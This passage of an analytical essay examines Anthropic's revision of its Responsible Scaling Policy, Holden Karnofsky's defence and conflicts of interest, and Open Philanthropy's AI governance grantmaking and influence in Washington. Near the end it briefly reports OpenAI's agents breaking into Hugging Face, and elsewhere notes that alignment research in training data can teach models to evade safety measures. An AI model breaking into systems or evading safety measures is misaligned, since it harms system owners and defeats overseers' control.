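Other people had relied on the earlier promise. Anthropic had described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Other companies copied it, and lawmakers drew on the resulting frameworks. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and that the policy had always allowed for competitors not following it. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a stronger commitment.

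The history of that exception supports the critics. Williams and Freund point out that in the 2023 version it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to cover competitors who reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Readers of the original policy therefore had good reason to think that Anthropic would stop.

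The timing also looks bad. The old policy had a lower threshold for AI that could do the work of a junior researcher, and crossing it would have required Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. On 10 February 2026 the company decided that its newest model had not crossed the threshold, but Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold two weeks later. Anthropic had published a report on the risk anyway, which weakens the suspicion that it was avoiding the work. Karnofsky's defence was that waiting until the last possible moment would have sent a worse message to other companies.

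Flexibility also leaves more room for self-serving judgement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must also approve if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' AI is dangerous anyway. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If his reasons for that confidence are weak, a policy that relies on his judgement will be weak too.

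Karnofsky accepted that people who distrust companies have reason to want rigid rules. But he thought such rules could lock a company into the wrong precautions, or encourage it to follow their wording without serving their purpose. He wanted outsiders to compare what companies publish, and hoped that good reports from one would embarrass the others into improving theirs. Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably, because they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic would probably not keep. They still worried that other companies would drop their promises without publishing more, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

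Karnofsky is right that a binding rule does not remove self-interest, because the company still decides whether a model has reached the rule's threshold. But by his own 2023 test, commercial interest alone could explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic therefore deserves little credit for the change until its later conduct shows that the change has improved safety.

### Karnofsky's ties and two tests of governance

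Karnofsky has unusually close ties to the companies he has advised. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and is the brother-in-law of its chief executive. Amodei previously worked at OpenAI, and Karnofsky disclosed in the 2023 essay that she owned equity in both companies. When he defended version 3.0, he was defending a policy he had led for his own employer. Anthropic does not allow anyone with a family member at the company to review its Risk Reports externally. This sensible standard suggests treating his account as well informed but coming from an interested party.

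Karnofsky's involvement with OpenAI began in 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and he joined its board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother, who worked at OpenAI. The grant gave him a say in the governance of a leading developer until he left the board in 2021.

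Karnofsky later used OpenAI as his example of a company under nonprofit control. In November 2023 its board used that control to dismiss Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board had complained about Altman's candour, not about a dangerous model, so this did not directly test whether a company can refuse profit. But it showed that a legal right to overrule a chief executive may be of little use if employees and investors revolt. Karnofsky's essay had warned about angry employees and investors asking what their shares were worth, and that warning has held up better than his hopes for legal structure.

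Anthropic's stock market listing, which the company filed for in October 2026 according to its *Announcements*, is another test. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect most of the board.

Both arrangements follow Karnofsky's advice, since directors are freer to refuse profit and most need not depend on shareholders for their seats. The arrangements do less to protect against bad judgement by the company's leaders, who include Karnofsky's wife. Employees will also own shares whose price they can check every day, so the board could face the same pressure that defeated OpenAI's board.

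### What would show that flexible policies work better

No leading developer has yet taken a long pause to keep a binding promise, so nobody can compare the two approaches directly, though the events of late 2026 offer some early evidence.

Karnofsky predicted that companies would be more honest about their models if admitting danger did not force them to stop. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a good test of this prediction. One way to cross it is for AI to help double the pace of progress. In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models of 15 July might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that figures in the private version of the report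 implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. A week before 15 July, Anthropic had revised the definition so that AI merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes would not count.

On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. This fits Karnofsky's prediction, because the old policy could have required a pause after the same admission. But Anthropic made the admission in a document for investors, and securities law penalises companies that hide important risks. A similar admission in an ordinary Risk Report, with no share sale approaching, would be stronger evidence.

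Outside reviewers also need to be able to publish the evidence behind their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see extensive private data but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before publication. If reviewers with full access repeatedly found more danger than the company had reported, that would count heavily against flexible policies.

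The Roadmap has a better record so far. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company finished building an automated system for finding jailbreaks, nearly three months early. It had set out to match the combined efforts of the hundreds of people it rewards for finding them. However, Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and meeting this goal early is weak evidence of how the company would treat one that threatened its revenue.

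Costly decisions are therefore the most useful evidence. On 30 November Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic took both steps without a general promise to pause. The case for flexibility would be much stronger if Anthropic kept the pause while rivals gained customers, and if its records showed that the Risk Reports or Roadmap had influenced the decision. The case would be weaker if commercial pressure led Anthropic to resume releases before the safeguards were ready, or if other developers claimed the same freedom to proceed but published nothing comparable about their own risks.

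## What a funder should support: research, expertise or specific policies

A funder has to work by paying other people, since it cannot hold back a model or pass a law itself, and it often pays them years before anyone knows whether their work will help. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) that he had trouble finding "intermediate goals", nearer aims such as a particular regulation, that would clearly improve the outcome of transformative AI.

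Open Philanthropy did not know whether achieving some goals would do good or harm, a problem Muehlhauser called "sign uncertainty". Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might favour development in countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics more cooperative by raising economic growth, or it might leave less time to make AI safe.

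### What sign uncertainty costs

Muehlhauser gave a worked example. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. The expected benefit is 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. Now suppose the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, which leaves a 40% chance of doing nothing. The expected benefit becomes

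(0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units,

and each unit costs $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but it has become half as good a use of money. The cost climbs steeply from there. With a 30% chance of harm it is $100,000 a unit, and with a 40% chance the grant achieves nothing on average at any price.

Open Philanthropy makes grants only above a certain expected benefit per dollar, so doubling a project's cost can rule it out. It was willing to fund many projects that might fail in the hope of a few large successes, but it held projects that might backfire to a higher standard.

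Open Philanthropy favoured research and people over particular laws. A study that finds nothing useful wastes money but seldom does damage, and a trained official can change their mind when the evidence changes, but a bad law may stay in force for years. The 37 grants that Muehlhauser listed for 2015 to 2020 went mostly to universities, think tanks, scholarships and careers advice.

Training people does not remove the uncertainty, because someone who learned the field on a grant may later promote a harmful policy or take a job that speeds up AI. Training postpones the hard decisions to a time when people should know more, which helps only if they do learn more by then.

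### Three bottlenecks and "AI crunch time"

In 2021 Muehlhauser gave a more personal account for readers who already shared his concerns. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good grants in AI governance, and he blamed three bottlenecks:

- Very few people were longtermists, meaning people who give great weight to how their actions affect the distant future. He guessed a few thousand worldwide, and far fewer had the skills for AI governance.
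- The field lacked strategic clarity. With clearer goals, Open Philanthropy could have paid anyone who pursued them well, whatever their philosophy.
- It was hard to design research that would supply this clarity if the researchers did not think about the questions from a longtermist perspective.

He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced colleagues. They did not agree on which goals would do more good than harm, or even on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk. He suspected that they agreed less than they had a few years earlier.

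He advised building credibility through years of useful work and being in a position to help during an "AI crunch time", a period of 1 to 20 years in which people might make the most important decisions about transformative AI. If such a period came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He expected many of the decisions to fall to national security and technology officials in the United States, China and a few other places, and to companies with very large computing resources.

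The forecasts have since moved towards the early end of that range. Someone who took his advice in 2021 had only four years before the range began, which is long enough to become a congressional aide but rarely long enough to become a senior official.

Muehlhauser pointed readers to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship, which accepted people who did not yet know much about policymaking. Open Philanthropy also funded fellows from Horizon, a separate programme that places people with technical knowledge in government. By October 2023, Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to a Politico investigation that Lazzaro (2023) summarised for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

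### Was strategic clarity hard to get, or had nobody tried?

One reader of the 2021 post, who had helped governments with long-term decisions, thought Muehlhauser was too pessimistic. The reader had seen almost no attempt to list possible goals, plan for different scenarios or run tabletop exercises, all of which are routine in other long-term fields. Staff at several leading organisations had told him that nobody was doing this kind of policy research. He had found useful aims fairly easy to identify, such as making sure that the people who would make decisions in a crisis were well prepared.

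Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of such work in private, but that it had usually failed to persuade anyone who did not already agree. Some people doubted even the goal of making governments better informed about AI, often because they expected it to make little difference rather than to do harm.

His reply only partly answers the objection. Outsiders cannot check or improve on private work, and its failure to persuade a small group is weak evidence of what open research could achieve. Karnofsky's nearcasting was a public attempt to reduce the same uncertainty, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned a survey.

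In October and November 2022 the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 229 people with knowledge of the field how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, and 107 (47%) replied. Its announcement of the project, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, gives no figures on how far the respondents agreed, so it does not show whether the disagreement that Muehlhauser described had narrowed. The results went into a separate summary, which readers at first had to request and could share only under certain conditions. A team member later noted that the survey came before ChatGPT, whose release created new opportunities to make policy and left some odd gaps in the list of goals.

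A 2023 survey, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, did find broad agreement on what leading AI companies should do. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied, and on average they agreed with all 50 proposed practices. It is easier to agree that a company should take a precaution than that a law requiring it would work as intended.

### From caution about governments to a list of laws

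In February 2023, Karnofsky wrote in Cold Takes' *How major governments can help with the most important century* that he was still "honestly nervous" about most ways governments might get involved. He thought they found it much harder than companies to drop rules that no longer made sense, and he worried that they would treat AI mainly as a contest with other countries.

He therefore wanted governments to keep their options open. They could hire and train people who understood the most serious risks, fund alignment research through existing science agencies, and help companies protect their models from theft. His main concrete suggestion was to gather intelligence on other countries' AI, because knowing that a rival was far behind could prevent a needless race.

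Seven weeks later, Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, named specific policies. He thought the United States generally regulated too much, but made an exception for a technology that many of its own experts feared could be catastrophic. His ideas included:

- Licences for developing the most advanced models and for assembling large clusters of chips.
- Compulsory security and independent testing for those models.
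- Security features on chips, which could help officials verify compliance or shut the chips down in an emergency.
- Compulsory reporting of AI incidents and clearer liability for harm.
- An exemption from antitrust law so that companies could work together on safety.

Muehlhauser stressed that these were his own opinions, that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might do harm. He also disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares. His policy judgements were unstable. For example, he left out subsidies for American chip manufacturing, which he had weakly favoured a year earlier. By April 2023 he weakly opposed them because they might bring transformative AI sooner, and he said more analysis could change his mind again.

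Muehlhauser and Karnofsky disagreed less than their posts suggest. Muehlhauser thought creating the ability to slow AI during the most dangerous period mattered more than slowing it immediately, and tracking chips or building off switches would preserve that option. But licensing would have required the kind of early, specific regulation that made Karnofsky nervous.

By 2025 Open Philanthropy had a more settled plan. Berger and Oehlsen divided its work into visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility means finding out what advanced AI can do, through model tests, forecasting and journalism. Safeguards include technical research, company policies such as if-then commitments, and laws. Berger and Oehlsen named California's SB 53 and a bipartisan bill in Congress as examples of valuable proposals. Capacity means training people and building organisations.

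This was mostly a change of emphasis. The main difference was that senior staff were now willing to say publicly which laws they liked. The 2020 strategy had already allowed for advocacy on the few goals that seemed clearly good, and the 2025 plan kept the research and the fellowships. Around the end of 2024, Muehlhauser said that most of the funding still went to developing talent and basic knowledge, and that his team spent almost no time promoting particular policies itself. When Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme in October 2025, Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) announced that it was not leaving any area of grantmaking.

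### Watney's strategy and the growth in spending

Coefficient Giving closed its *Request for Proposals* for governance work on 25 January 2026 so that staff could spend more time finding and filling important gaps. It had invited proposals on six subjects, from law to international agreements, and first grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year. Reviewers considered whether applicants had thought about how their projects might go wrong.

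In July, Caleb Watney took charge of Coefficient Giving's work on American AI policy (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). He had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on science, immigration and AI. Muehlhauser, who helped recruit him, still leads a team, which now focuses on international policy.

In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney does not expect a single law, treaty or technical breakthrough to solve the problem. He points out that expert advice can reverse quickly. Two or three years earlier, AI safety researchers wanted models to learn from alignment research during training. The emerging view now is that developers should exclude that research from training, because it can teach models to evade safety measures.

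He therefore wants institutions that can notice such changes and respond. One is the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. He thinks it could do its job properly for about $84 million a year. Others would be an independent body to investigate AI accidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, and a reserve of engineers with security clearances the government could call on quickly.

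Watney also wants policies ready before a crisis. Congress often does little about a subject for years and then acts within months, as it did after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If nobody has worked out the details and legal wording beforehand, legislators will use whatever is available, including rules written by industry. He wants support from both parties so that a new administration does not undo everything.

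This addresses sign uncertainty better than waiting for experts to agree, but does not remove it. Someone still has to decide which policies to prepare, and a mistaken one may pass quickly in a crisis. A more capable agency can also do more damage if its leaders care mainly about beating China, as Karnofsky feared. Watney's case is strongest for bodies that mainly gather evidence, since almost any later policy would benefit from them.

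Spending has grown much faster than it did in the years when Muehlhauser could not find enough to fund. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed slightly more in August 2026 than in all of 2025. These totals include technical safety, security and field-building as well as governance, and the post gives no separate figure for governance. The largest grant it describes, $160 million, went to a new organisation for alignment research.

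Coefficient Giving has also made decisions faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, the organisation approved $10 million for an institute that will draw mathematicians into AI safety. Speed is easier to defend for technical research, where Muehlhauser had less often been unsure whether the work would do good or harm. For policy grants, a shorter investigation leaves less time to ask whether success might do harm.

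### Did one funder gain too much influence?

The 2023 Politico investigation found that Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy working on AI or a related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner. Lazzaro called the influence covert, though she noted that a 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, allows nonprofits to pay such salaries. In the same month as the investigation, Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that Moskovitz and others were also funding several new think tanks in Washington.

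Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 raised further suspicion. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz complained that fellows might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

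That move ended his personal profit from the shares, but the charity still has more to give away if Anthropic prospers. The Next Web raised the related concern in September 2026 that a fall in AI shares would also shrink the budget for scrutinising AI. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the organisation was not becoming "the Anthropic Foundation".

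Open Philanthropy's defenders can point to the variety of people it supports. Muehlhauser says its grantees often promote opposing policies and that several regularly criticise the leading AI companies. Berger and Oehlsen cite two groups they funded that reached conflicting conclusions about whether language models help people make biological weapons. The policies Muehlhauser listed in 2023 would have imposed licences, testing and liability on Anthropic as well as its rivals.

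This is good evidence that the funder does not dictate conclusions, but weaker evidence against the charge of undue influence, because a funder can shape a debate just by deciding which questions have well-paid experts. When one source pays for staff in so many key offices, the public should at least be able to see who pays each staff member.

### Quiet insiders and excluded groups

Other critics share the funder's worries about AI but think it relies too much on insiders. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has argued that institutions linked to effective altruism avoid funding public campaigns for a pause because they fear losing influence with AI companies. Open Philanthropy grew up alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using evidence and reasoning. An essay about the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress,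 called for much more advocacy, arguing that governance work matters only if it changes what AI companies do.

Muehlhauser replied that rejecting a project does not mean he thinks it is bad, since Open Philanthropy may be the wrong funder or may have other priorities that quarter. He also said that AI companies deserve more criticism than they get. The 2025 plan lists broad public awareness of AI among the things worth supporting. The critics still describe the early strategy fairly, since it depended on patient people earning the trust of officials. That made sense when crunch time might have been decades away. If it has begun, there is less time for private credibility to influence policy and a stronger case for public campaigns, although these could turn AI safety into a partisan cause.

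The charge that the main donor's limits exclude some groups has the clearest support, because Coefficient Giving admits it. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving concedes that some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures, and that relying so heavily on one donor creates blind spots.

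Muehlhauser said he recommended such groups to other donors and that the shortage was of good proposals, not money. One critic doubted this, arguing that other donors turned down most of the referrals and that the prospect of rejection discouraged people from starting conservative groups. If so, the donor's limits could have caused the shortage of proposals. Coefficient Giving also told potential donors that it could usually find them AI safety projects 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next grant in the field. This was a sales pitch, and the donor's limits were only one of the reasons it gave, but it suggests that the limits keep Good Ventures from funding some better projects. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger reports that the money it directed from other donors more than doubled in 2025.

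### Evidence that expertise changed policy

Muehlhauser took his model of success from nuclear weapons policy. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a study of what might happen to the Soviet arsenal as the country broke up. Its authors briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who soon introduced a law to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Nunn said the study had an "astounding effect". But one of its authors, Ash Carter, later recalled that the senators and their staff had already been working on a similar scheme. The grant may only have improved or sped up a law that would have been written anyway.

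The best-documented case in AI has the same difficulty. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the centre's funding. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the Biden White House in 2021 and hired Ben Buchanan from CSET. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on selling advanced chips to China. He told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper found no evidence that donors had directed him.

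Expertise that the funder supported probably affected a major policy, though rivalry with China might have produced something similar anyway. It is less clear whether the effect was good, and in 2023 Muehlhauser himself saw both pros and cons in the chip controls. The Trump administration later rescinded a Biden-era rule on chip exports, which supports Watney's view that a policy needs support from both parties to last.

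Other results are easier to confirm but further from policy. Developers and government institutes check new models for hacking and biological risks using tests that the funder paid for. After OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood Research, a long-standing grantee, to help analyse the incident. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise would not exist without philanthropy. These examples show that grants produced skills people wanted in an emergency, but not that the grants changed any law.

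Better measurement would start with the fellowships. If a programme had more strong finalists than places, it could choose among them by lottery and compare the careers of those selected and those turned away several years later. It could also assign fellows to willing congressional offices by lottery and see whether the offices that received fellows wrote different bills or asked better questions at hearings than those that didn't. For think tanks, researchers could trace a law's wording back through its drafts and ask legislative staff, including opponents of the law, where the ideas came from.

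Neither method can show whether the resulting policy did good. To judge that, the funder would need to publish a forecast before each large policy grant of what it expects to change, how likely success is, and how likely success is to do harm. Muehlhauser's example already includes the numbers needed for such a forecast.
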